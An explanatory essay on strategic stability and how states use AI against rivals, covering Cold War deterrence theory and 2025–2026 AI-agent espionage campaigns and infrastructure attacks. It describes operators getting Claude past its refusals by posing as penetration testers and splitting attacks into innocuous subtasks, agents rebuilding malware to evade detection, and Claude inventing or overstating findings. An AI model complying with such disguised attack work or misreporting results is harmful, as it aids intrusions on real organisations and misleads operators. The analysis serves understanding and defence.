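# How states use AI to weaken rival countries, and how the spread of AI to more actors affects strategic stability

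## Rivalry, strategic stability and AI-enabled actors

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states feel no pressure to strike first or escalate, so war between them happens only if someone deliberately chooses it. Strategists developed the idea in the 1950s for two governments with nuclear weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI) now affects strategic stability in two ways. First, states use AI to spy on rivals, damage their infrastructure, steal from them, sway their publics and find targets for their own forces. Second, the same tools are reaching smaller governments, companies, contractors, criminal groups and individuals, most of whom the original theory did not cover.

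### Weakening a rival without conquering it

States practiced subversion long before they had AI. In *A Measure Short of War*, Massari (2026) interviewed the historian Jill Kastner, who wrote a history of subversion with the political scientist William Wohlforth. Kastner uses the term for hostile action by a state on a rival's territory, meant to weaken the rival or change its foreign policy. Athens and Sparta secretly paid orators in each other's cities. In the 1870s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck used bribes and a press campaign to nudge the French public toward keeping its republic, because he thought a restored French monarchy would endanger the new German state.

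Each method harms the victim in a different way. Spying exposes secrets, so plans and defences stop working as intended. Sabotage destroys equipment or makes it unreliable. Theft transfers money or technology to another country. The Cipher Brief's *Welcome to the Gray Zone and the Future of Great Power Competition* reports 97 North Korean cyberattacks between 2017 and 2024 that caused around $3.6 billion in damage. Persuasion changes what voters and officials believe. Coercion uses a threat to make the rival give something up. Limited force, such as a single air strike, destroys one target without bringing down the state.

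Kastner attributes the appeal of subversion to its low cost and flexibility. It is far cheaper than massing troops, the subverter can ease off if the victim looks ready to retaliate, and the victim's leaders can choose how to respond as long as their public does not know. Subversion also often fails. Philip II of Spain backed Catholic uprisings and assassination plots against Elizabeth I of England, but these failed, and he sent the Armada in 1588. Kastner finds that fear of escalation mostly limits subversion between great powers to propaganda and disinformation, while large states treat small ones much more harshly.

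Kastner also doubts that technology changes much in the long run, since whatever helps the subverter ends up helping the defender. That judgement deserves weight because Kastner has examined cases spanning more than two thousand years. But in nearly all of those cases, skilled people had to run each operation, and it is still unclear whether the pattern will hold once software can do much of the skilled work.

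### The threshold of armed conflict

American officials call the space between peace and war the gray zone. The National Intelligence Council (2024), which writes long-range assessments for the US government, places it beyond ordinary diplomacy and trade but short of armed conflict, and expects coercion and subversion there to increase. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners*, states operate there to weaken an adversary without crossing the threshold that would "legally or politically" compel a military response, though the legal threshold differs from the political one.

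The legal threshold for an armed conflict between states is low. RULAC, a database that classifies armed conflicts, relies on a 1995 decision by the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, under which an armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other, however slight. Fighting between a government and an armed group counts only if the violence is protracted and the group is organised. Neither case requires a declaration of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?*, treats armed conflict as a matter of fact, whatever the parties call it. Lawyers still disagree about whether a cyberattack that damages only data counts as armed force.

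Whether an attack warrants a response is a political decision that governments make case by case. A government can hardly avoid responding to the loss of a warship, but it may prefer to say little when its freight companies lose a week of records, and attackers know this. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that the main targets abroad are often energy companies, defence contractors, logistics networks and private citizens of allied countries, rather than anything the US government owns.

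### Where the idea of strategic stability came from

Two American books from 1946 set out the problem of strategic stability, as Michael Gerson recounts in a chapter of *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013). Bernard Brodie held that atomic bombs threatened cities, and that the certainty of retaliation would make any attack pointless. William Borden replied, in effect, that a sensible attacker would target the other side's bombers rather than its cities. If a surprise attack could destroy the means of retaliation, retaliation would no longer be certain.

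Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, turned this worry into a test. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) calculated that even a bomber in a strong shelter, well away from the others, would have about one chance in a million of surviving an attack by such an enemy. On this view, deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force, and an attacker needs to defeat it at only one. The force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its target.

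In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether fear could lead two fully rational players to war even if both prefer peace and neither makes a mistake. Suppose each sees a small chance that the other will attack. Each then realises that the other has the same worry, which gives both a reason to strike early. An attack now seems more likely, which strengthens that reason, and so on.

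In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) argued that each side should want both sides' retaliatory forces to be safer and under less pressure to launch quickly, an idea that sounded odd at the time. In the foreword to Colby and Gerson, Schelling recalls senators asking Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, why he was pleased that the Soviets were building forces the United States could not destroy. McNamara answered that the Soviets would think of attacking only if they believed themselves vulnerable.

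Smaller arsenals can therefore be less stable than larger ones, as Schelling pointed out in *The strategy of conflict* when discussing limits on missile numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that both sides have equal forces and each attacking missile has an 80 percent chance of destroying one missile on the other side. With 100 missiles each, a first strike leaves about 20 for retaliation. With 500 each, it leaves about 100. If deterrence requires 50 surviving missiles, only the larger arsenals are stable.

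### Disputes over the definition

Strategists have never agreed on what strategic stability means. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, prefers a narrow definition, in which a deterrence relationship is stable if neither side has reason to change its forces, or to use them, out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, widens the same Cold War idea to cover any relationship in which two or more countries perceive a stable balance of capabilities and intentions, so that nobody needs to start or escalate a war except deliberately. The wider definition suits AI better, since most hostile uses of AI involve no nuclear weapon. But it is less precise, and Acton rightly warns that people who debate stability without agreeing on a definition are mostly arguing about different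 things.

Some critics reject the whole approach. Acton cites Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter, who complained in a 1988 essay that it treats war as a misunderstanding about who is about to attack. Acton replies that the theory is meant to explain what happens once states are in a serious dispute, and whether their weapons then lead them to escalate further than they intended, rather than why the dispute began.

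*Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay on Schelling's own record, raises a more awkward objection. In 1961, around the time he was finishing a book on how arms control could prevent unwanted war, Schelling advised President Kennedy to treat nuclear weapons in the Berlin crisis as bargaining tools, with detonations meant to raise the level of risk. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, saw the flaw. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and someone would soon decide to launch an all-out first strike. Any account of how states weaken each other has to allow for the fact that the same government wants stability and also wants to frighten its rivals.

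### Crises, arms races and two kinds of first strike

Most definitions of strategic stability have two parts. Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, gives the standard version for nuclear rivals, in which neither side has an incentive to strike first in a crisis or to expand its nuclear arms.

Crisis stability concerns the pressure to strike first during a confrontation. On October 18, 1969, at the height of a border crisis with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put China's nuclear forces on alert because he feared that a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent. No attack came, but a rival can mistake a defensive alert for preparation to fire. CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, notes that even seemingly routine military preparations can add to the pressure to strike first.

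Arms-race stability concerns the pressure to build up forces in peacetime. Early in 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike in the summer of 1961. Acton thinks that worry about the survival of Soviet forces helped prompt Khrushchev to authorise a large build-up of long-range weapons and to put missiles in Cuba. The missiles in Cuba led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, which is a good reason to accept Acton's view that arms-race instability and crisis instability are one phenomenon on different timescales.

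*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to avoid calling AI competition as a whole an "arms race", because AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses. However, they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI.

Writers on stability also often confuse pre-emptive and preventive attacks. A pre-emptive attack answers a strike that the attacker believes to be imminent. Soviet war plans in the 1960s, Acton writes, relied entirely on pre-empting an American attack, partly because Soviet planners were sure that the Americans intended the same. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor before it began operating, to keep Iraq from building a bomb in the years ahead. Pre-emption depends on a warning, so a faulty sensor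 can cause a mistaken attack, while prevention depends on a forecast and can result from an inflated estimate of a rival's research.

### Models, agents and the people who use them

Horowitz uses "artificial intelligence" to mean machines performing tasks that people once thought required human intelligence. What counts as AI changes over time. For example, people called chess programs AI until the programs began beating humans, and then considered them ordinary software.

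Most of today's prominent AI systems run on a model, a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts by training on data until the outputs are useful. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers usually keep such models on computers they control and sell access, so they can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. An open-weight model is one whose parameters other people can download, so they can run the model on their own machines. The developer then cannot take the model back or see how they use it.

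An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to pursue a goal through many steps, with little human direction between them. A chatbot can explain a report on a company's network, while an agent with the right access can gather the material for the report, write it, and find and fill any gaps. Agents can run on either frontier or open-weight models, so limiting access to frontier models does not stop people from running agents on open-weight ones.

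An AI-enabled actor is a state, organisation or person that AI makes materially more able to cause harm. For a given government, the external actors are other states, foreign criminal or militant groups, and proxies, which are groups or companies that act for a state and make it easier for that state to deny responsibility. The domestic actors are the companies that build AI, military contractors, the government's own agencies, political or military factions, and individuals. A government can regulate, prosecute or dismiss domestic actors, but it has to rely mainly on defence, diplomacy and threats against external ones.

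The same company can fall on both sides of this division. Washington treats an American AI developer as a domestic matter, while Beijing sees it as a foreign power's asset. If one of the developer's products does damage in China, Chinese officials have to guess whether anyone in the US government ordered it. Cold War theorists seldom faced this problem because governments owned the weapons that mattered. Jim Mitre of RAND notes in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that governments, by contrast, are not the ones developing this technology. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, adds that military AI could speed up proliferation and strengthen non-state groups, increasing instability unless states manage it carefully.

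### RAND's five problems

Mitre's list of five problems is a useful overview of the whole subject. He presented it to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025, drawing on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. The list concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Mitre defines as AI with human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could supply, on demand, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the best 1 percent of humans.

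- Wonder weapons. One state might suddenly gain a decisive advantage. Mitre's example is a first cyber strike so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in kind, which is Borden's surprise attack moved onto computer networks.
- Systemic shifts. AGI might change the balance of power more gradually, for instance by favouring forces that search over forces that hide. Here Mitre expects the state that adopts the technology well to gain more than the state that invents it.
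- Empowered nonexperts. A system could act as a "malicious mentor" and talk an unskilled person through the making of a dangerous weapon. Mitre is careful to say that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, though he thinks that progress in related fields is lowering the practical barriers too.
- Artificial entities. An AGI might act with enough independence to count as an actor itself, perhaps against its operators' intentions. It would fit neither the external nor the domestic category.
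- Instability. The race for AGI might bring on a conflict before anyone has built it, because governments will act on what they believe a rival is about to achieve.

According to the consultancy NSI's summary of a talk with the same title, Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, tight control of the best models might keep them from nonexperts but also convince a rival state that it is falling hopelessly behind.

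CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, divides the American-Chinese competition into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one comes to the brink of it, one has it alone, and both have it. The motive for a preventive attack should be strongest when one state is at the brink and the other is not. CNAS also warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart, since AGI might arrive without a clear moment that outsiders could observe. A government could then act solely on its own intelligence estimate of when AGI arrives.

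The AI that Mitre and Predd describe in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which would match or exceed human abilities, does not yet exist. They call it a technically credible possibility and leave its timing open. Most of the evidence about hostile uses of AI comes from systems already in service, which are less general and still rely heavily on human direction. Horowitz deliberately limits his analysis to such systems. He expects states that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI, but he concedes that no one can test this yet because militaries have only recently begun to bring AI into their nuclear systems.

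## Breaking into a rival's networks with AI agents

Much of the public evidence about hostile uses of AI comes from cyber espionage, because security companies investigate break-ins and often publish what they find. Attackers usually choose a target, study its systems from outside (reconnaissance), get into one machine, move to more valuable ones, copy the data they want, and set up a way to return. Until recently, trained people had to do most of this by hand, so the size of a state's hacking force limited how many networks it could attack at once.

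Most of the detail on these break-ins comes from three campaigns. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), by the American AI developer Anthropic, disclosed one of them. Anthropic found that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes works for the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's model Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent and closing the accounts.

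GTG-20006, apparently a Russian espionage group, also used Claude as its main tool. It targeted ministries, embassies, think tanks and makers of military drones, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists it among the operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the largest of the three campaigns. CrowdStrike, an American security company, uses the name Vapor Panda for a group that it says is based in China. The group began using ARTEX on October 17, 2026, and within 11 days it had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. ARTEX is a framework for penetration testing, in which testers break into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. It connects a language model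 to hacking tools and divides the work among several agents. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), ARTEX has no model of its own, so users must connect one. Vapor Panda mostly used the Chinese model DeepSeek.

### Choosing targets

People still decide whom to attack. GTG-1002's operators entered a target, and their software then directed Claude to attack it. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in Vapor Panda's campaign, a person also picks the targets and sets the goals, and the model chooses which commands to run.

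AI agents mainly increase the number of targets attackers can pursue. CrowdStrike's analysts, quoted in The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026), think that ARTEX lets a small team pursue more targets than it could by hand, while the mission of the group using it, Vapor Panda, stays much the same. Vapor Panda's targets included foreign ministries on several continents, one European country's presidency and intelligence bodies, and telecommunications companies in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines. In one operation, it targeted 19 American organisations in the pharmaceutical, semiconductor, defence, nuclear and financial sectors.

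Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so GTG-1002's operators first had to deceive it. They pretended to work for legitimate security firms and told the model that it was testing defences. Their software also split the attack into small technical jobs that looked ordinary individually. The deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The FBI reports that ARTEX users, by contrast, mostly choose DeepSeek's "Flash" models, which are capable, fairly cheap, and show no observable safeguards when the user presents the work as penetration testing.

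### Reconnaissance and entry

Humans now do almost none of the reconnaissance. Claude catalogued the systems of several of GTG-1002's targets at the same time, kept a separate record for each, and listed hundreds of services with hardly any guidance. Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work on hostile groups, tried ARTEX. In *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026), he said it did what a human tester would do, at a scale and speed no human could match.

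Because searching for weaknesses now takes so little effort, agents can check systems that human attackers might have skipped. The FBI finds ARTEX especially good at exploiting neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and applications built for staff. A ministry that guards its main website well may have forgotten a supplier portal from years ago.

GTG-1002's operators kept close control over entry into target networks. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours scanning the target, finding a flaw, and writing and testing a program to exploit it. The break-in went ahead only after a person had spent two to ten minutes, or about 1 to 14 percent of the total time, reading the results and approving it.

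GTG-20006 relied more on deceiving people than on software flaws. Its agents used public information to build lists of victims, registered web addresses, set up servers, sent deceptive emails, and watched for anyone who fell for them. Human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions that drove the process. The group also broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels, and redirected guests' connections to offer them malicious software. It could then combine data from guests' devices with hotel records to identify people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers.

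Vapor Panda broke in using familiar methods. To attack a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent authentication keys from 2022 that apparently nobody had changed. The agent used them to read mailboxes, found further access details in a user's sent mail, and reached the internal network with the help of another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 leak. States have collected stolen credentials for years, and much of this material has probably gone unused for lack of people to test it, so agents could make these old collections valuable again.

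Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, quotes Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, who also says that most attackers are "still going after known, unfixed issues", only much faster and on a larger scale. Google found one system, exploit_agent, that studied software updates to work out which flaws they fixed, then built attacks on computers that did not yet have the updates. Attackers have always been able to use published fixes to find flaws, but such a system lets them exploit those flaws much sooner, so each day that an organisation delays an update becomes riskier.

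### Moving through the network

The first machine attackers enter is rarely the one they want. They usually have to collect passwords and other credentials, find out which systems each one opens, and work toward an administrator's account. GTG-1002 left most of this to Claude, which tested the credentials across the victim's systems and mapped which accounts could reach which systems. People reviewed the credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems.

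Sabin, citing Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), describes a group with links to China that needed as little as 15 minutes to get deep inside one victim's systems. The FBI says some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In such cases, a security team that read its alerts the next morning would find the attackers already in control.

These are the fastest cases, however. A campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky investigated gives a more complete picture. Zorz reports that Chinese-speaking operators broke into schools and universities in Africa and Latin America by hand, looked around for about a day, and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they installed an agent, it secured its access and surveyed the first machine within two minutes, then mapped the wider network in about five hours. A few days later, it took less than an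 hour to spread, collect passwords from several machines and export a database. It took three to four days from the agent's arrival to control of administrators' accounts. The steps with known times add up to only about six hours, so the agent spent most of that period waiting, perhaps for someone to decide what to do next.

Persistence may matter as much as speed. When one route failed, Vapor Panda's agents tried another, and they kept a shared record of their findings. In a single intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens (word fragments that models process). At illustrative prices of 10 cents and $3 per million tokens, that would cost $140 and $4,200 respectively, both small sums beside the pay of a skilled hacking team. Bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026) cites CrowdStrike's figure of more than 1,500 commands an hour,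 over 37 times the rate of a human operator. But useful results don't necessarily rise in proportion, since an agent that guesses wrongly 30 times before succeeding has issued 31 commands for one result.

### Stealing data and keeping access

Anthropic found that Claude worked most independently once GTG-1002 had reached the data. At one victim, the model spent two to six hours copying a database, picking out the accounts with the most privileges and sorting the material by its intelligence value. A person then spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. The sorting may be the bigger change for a spy agency, because stolen data is useless until someone has read it, and until now that took analysts who knew the language and the subject.

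AI now lets a single group process large amounts of stolen data. GTG-20006 used it to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes. The group took the complete development kit for a vision system from one drone company and spent several days reverse-engineering it, which revealed the product's design, parts and suppliers, as well as an unannounced model. It exported the mailboxes of at least two drone component manufacturers. It took over the WhatsApp accounts of former senior Ukrainian officials and copied conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa.

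Spies usually want to stay in a network after the first theft. Claude kept detailed records of GTG-1002's progress, so one operator could take over from another. Anthropic also has evidence that the group passed its access to other teams for longer operations.

GTG-20006 went further and automated the laborious task of keeping malicious programs from being detected. Security products recognise many such programs by their signatures, which are patterns in the code that earlier victims helped to identify. Attackers used to have to rewrite their tools each time defenders published a new signature. GTG-20006 had agents test its programs against known security products. If a product detected a program, the agents modified and rebuilt it until it escaped detection, then deployed the new version.

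Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, though it adds that capable attackers can stay ahead of new detections "at least in theory". That qualification is fair, because an attacker who rebuilds a program to look different still has to do something with it, such as exporting a whole mailbox or logging in from a strange device. Rebuilding should therefore hurt defenders who watch for unusual behaviour much less than those who rely on signatures.

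Lasting access is also where espionage begins to affect strategic stability. An intruder who can read a ministry's mail could use the same foothold to shut down its systems, and the ministry often cannot tell which the intruder intends. Agents let a state hold many more such footholds at once. In a crisis, a government that discovers several in its defence networks may think a rival is preparing to attack, even if the rival only wanted to read documents.

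### How many attacks succeeded

The largest numbers in these accounts are counts of targets, which may include organisations whose websites an agent scanned for a few minutes. Far fewer break-ins have been confirmed, and outsiders can check very little of the evidence that a particular state was responsible.

| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Confirmed break-ins | Published grounds for naming a state |
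|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 | "A handful" | Anthropic names China but gives no technical evidence |
| GTG-20006 | More than 20 | Email stolen from at least eight, besides other thefts | A Russian-speaking operator, targets and methods typical of Russian espionage, and a match with public reports on a group called Midnight Blizzard |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 | Nine | Instructions in Chinese, and a backdoor derived from ShadowPad, a tool that Chinese groups have long used |

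Vapor Panda's nine confirmed break-ins are less than 5 percent of its targets. CrowdStrike also saw the group trying passwords at 12 or more other organisations. The true number of break-ins could be higher, since investigators can't see everything. A low success rate also matters less when attempts take little effort. Suppose a team working by hand attacks 20 organisations and gets into one in five, for a total of four. A team with agents that attacks 200 and gets into only one in 20 would break into ten. Vapor Panda's victims were also valuable, and included the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and an interior ministry in the Middle East, as Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports. Bot Mutiny adds that no government or victim has been cited as confirming CrowdStrike's account.

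Anthropic's best-known figure, that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of GTG-1002's work, refers only to the tactical steps of the intrusions. Anthropic inferred it from the volume and pace of requests. The figure leaves out the skilled labour of building the attack software. It also doesn't measure the importance of the decisions through which people kept control of the operation, such as whom to attack, when to break in and what to steal.

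Claude was also unreliable. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a major discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. However, GTG-1002 was using 2025 models, and later groups may not have this problem. By October 2026, Vapor Panda's operator was running many intrusions at once, though still stepping in at decision points.

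The companies behind these accounts have something to sell. Anthropic argues in its GTG-1002 report that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. In its later report, Anthropic stresses that GTG-20006 and the other hackers it caught were not using its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which have extra safeguards. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes a Google defence product alongside its warning. CrowdStrike sells software meant to stop groups like Vapor Panda. These commercial interests do not make the findings false, and some of the evidence is unusually direct. Vapor Panda's ARTEX controller at times exposed its own files to the internet, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which the agents and their operator worked through the attacks. Anthropic could see what GTG-1002 asked Claude to do,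 but not what the group did with other tools. The evidence is much weaker for claims about how common such attacks are. Google, for example, did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had successfully attacked.

Even official warnings can leave it unclear whether an attack succeeded. The FBI's November overview of ARTEX says that an attack on customers of a cloud backup service "enabled access" to the accounts of more than 2,250 other organisations. The version of the same text in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days after the date on the FBI's document, says that the attack led to "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts, which would not by itself make the organisations potential victims of theft.

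Defenders have some advantages too. ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, which can set off alarms, though the FBI warns that its speed leaves little time to respond. The FBI also reports that security software on the machines blocked several attempts to move from one machine to a network's central servers. And agents can only exploit weaknesses that exist.

### The FBI notice of December 5, 2026

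The November overview dealt with one tool. On December 5 the FBI widened its warning in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which treats ARTEX as "one example of a broader shift" toward largely automated attacks. The FBI reports that attackers have used such tools since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement bodies. "Super intelligence" is simply the label that US agencies now use for AI, according to Constantin's *FBI warns hackers are using AI agents against government and infrastructure* (2026).

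The notice is useful mainly for its description of how agents behave. They decide faster than people, quickly change failed requests, and use newly found credentials. They may create several accounts within seconds. Some ARTEX attacks leave the word "artex" in file names or in the labels that a program sends when it contacts a website, which suggests that many users do not try to hide the tool. More careful attackers change the labels to reassuring words such as "authorized".

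Agents also tend to gain administrator access by combining several small mistakes in a network's configuration, none of which would look urgent by itself. An organisation that fixes only the flaws with the highest severity ratings can therefore leave a complete path to that access open. The FBI advises organisations to have their systems cut off compromised accounts and machines automatically and let staff review the decision afterwards, which suggests that it doubts people can still respond in time.

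The notice adds little evidence about states. It draws on FBI investigations and victims' reports, so it does more than summarize what companies have published. But Constantin points out that it names no victims, and the phrase "malicious cyber actors" covers criminals as well as spies. Criminals and spies both use ARTEX. The FBI's November overview mentions attackers who targeted South Korean financial institutions for money and stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

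### American use of offensive agents

Most of the companies that publish these investigations are American, and they mostly write about China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Anthropic's threat reports cover people who break its rules, so they would not include an American agency that used Claude with permission. As a result, the public record on the United States consists largely of plans and budgets, while the record on China and Russia consists of intrusions. This difference is weak evidence of which governments use AI to break into networks, because it mostly reflects who investigates whom.

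The US Army's plans are the best documented. For *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) obtained documents that Army Cyber Command had circulated to potential contractors. They describe a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, which would develop agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and able to identify and neutralise "threats/targets". Biddle reads the documents as a plan for attack, but Army Cyber Command also defends the Army's networks, so neutralising a threat could in principle mean removing an intruder from an American system. The programme is at an early stage, and the documents show what the Army wants but not that it has used such agents.

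The Chinese and Russian campaigns (GTG-1002, GTG-20006 and Vapor Panda) sought information, whereas ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would disable targets. The errors that Anthropic saw in Claude would therefore have worse consequences. A spying agent that invents a password wastes its operators' time, but an agent ordered to disable an air-defence computer might misidentify the machine and shut down a hospital's network or a system in a neutral country. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems such a mandate is "incredibly dangerous". Krueger leads an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so his opposition is unsurprising, but the danger he describes does not depend on his wider views. GTG-1002's operators dealt with that danger by requiring a person's approval before each break-in. It is unclear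 from the passages Biddle quotes whether the Army would require the same.

Cyber Command, which directs the US military's operations in computer networks, has increased its budget request for AI from $5 million to $138 million. The increase shows that AI has become a priority there, but actual spending may differ from the request, and the total does not separate funds for attack from funds for defence.

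The press has also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for electronic spying, uses Claude Mythos. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and helps protect American ones, and a model that is good at finding flaws would be useful for both. It has not been confirmed that the agency has used Mythos in an intrusion, but Chinese and Russian officials are unlikely to wait for confirmation before planning for it, just as American officials did not wait for China to admit to Vapor Panda.

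## Damaging infrastructure and stealing money and technology

After breaking into a water company's network, an intruder who wants to disrupt the company still has to work out what its machinery does, change something that matters, and keep the staff from undoing the change too soon. The attacking state then has to gain something from the disruption, such as public fear or a concession. Similarly, a thief has to learn how an exchange approves payments, get a false one approved, move the money before anyone can freeze it, and convert it into a form that can be spent.

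### From access to damage

AI helps attackers most in working out what the machinery does. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are small industrial computers that read sensors and switch pumps, valves and motors. Attackers once had to obtain a PLC or study its manuals, according to Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks in Sabin's *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026). A language model can now answer many of the questions they would have looked up. But a manual describes only the controller. The same stored number may represent a tank's level at one plant and a motor's speed at another, so an attacker who wants a particular result still has to study the plant itself.

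AI helps less with the later steps of an attack. A mechanical relief valve opens at a set pressure no matter what the controller commands. Staff can often run equipment by hand until engineers restore the controllers. Any political gain depends on how the rival's government reacts, which skill at writing code does little to influence.

### The Siemens advisory of August 2026

The clearest official evidence that attackers use AI against industrial equipment is a warning that five American agencies issued on August 19, 2026. The warning, *Defending an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, 2026), describes attackers who use public scanning services to find Siemens controllers exposed to the internet, then have AI write scripts that exploit known flaws and weak passwords. The scripts look like ordinary monitoring software and can read and change a controller's data. The main targets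 were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

The agencies concluded that AI was "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to write working attack scripts for industrial systems. They did not quantify the reduction, explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts, or name an attacker. They believe the attackers were exploring, testing their methods on particular models and preparing to cause disruption later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* likewise distinguishes this activity from confirmed destructive attacks.

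Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, told The Record that the activity was "the first half of an effects operation" and that the second half is easy (Greig, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, 2026). This is true of crude damage, since anyone who can change a controller's settings can probably break something. It is less true if the attacker wants to stop one factory on a chosen day without injuring anyone.

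Related attacks had caused limited disruption. Earlier in August, dozens of American water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian hackers. In some towns the attackers altered the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Sabin also cites a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers shut down a British power plant for four days, without affecting the wider supply. According to Sabin, the kind of device named in the Siemens advisory played a key role in the water attacks. AI may plausibly have contributed to them, but the agencies did not link the two.

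### The attacks on European refrigeration

On the night of October 11, 2026, attackers changed the defrost settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 French food retail sites. The equipment began heating the food, and fires broke out in at least 15 cases, according to *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a report by CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team. At one supermarket, an eight-hour defrost cycle raised temperatures to around 50°C. The attackers had also changed the alarm thresholds so that staff would not notice for hours. IntelFusions' *France blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026) reports that retail directors put the possible cost in the tens of millions of euros.

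None of this seems to have required AI. CERT-FR does not mention AI in its account. It traces the attack to an Iranian unit that has had scripts for controlling several brands of industrial equipment since at least June 2024. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) calls the method "trivial" because the systems were open to the internet and still had their default passwords. The security company Sekoia counted about 1,700 exposed systems of one brand, Danfoss, in France alone, most running outdated software.

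Refrigerators were also unusually easy to understand. A defrost setting does the same thing in every shop, so the attackers could learn one system and repeat the attack hundreds of times. The attackers may have used AI without leaving any sign of it. But if a state can spoil food at 700 sites with old methods, AI matters more for targets that differ from one another and take longer to learn.

France has blamed the Shahid Kaveh unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. CERT-FR gives four reasons:

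- The attackers' servers had also scanned French energy and water equipment in a way that the unit is known for.
- The attackers used a scanning tool that the unit usually uses.
- A propaganda outlet linked to the unit publicised the attack by October 13.
- Investigators found traces of Farsi on the servers.

The shared servers are the best evidence of who was responsible, because other groups can use the same scanning tool or plant a few words of Farsi. Two pro-Russian groups also claimed responsibility, but the details in their video were already public.

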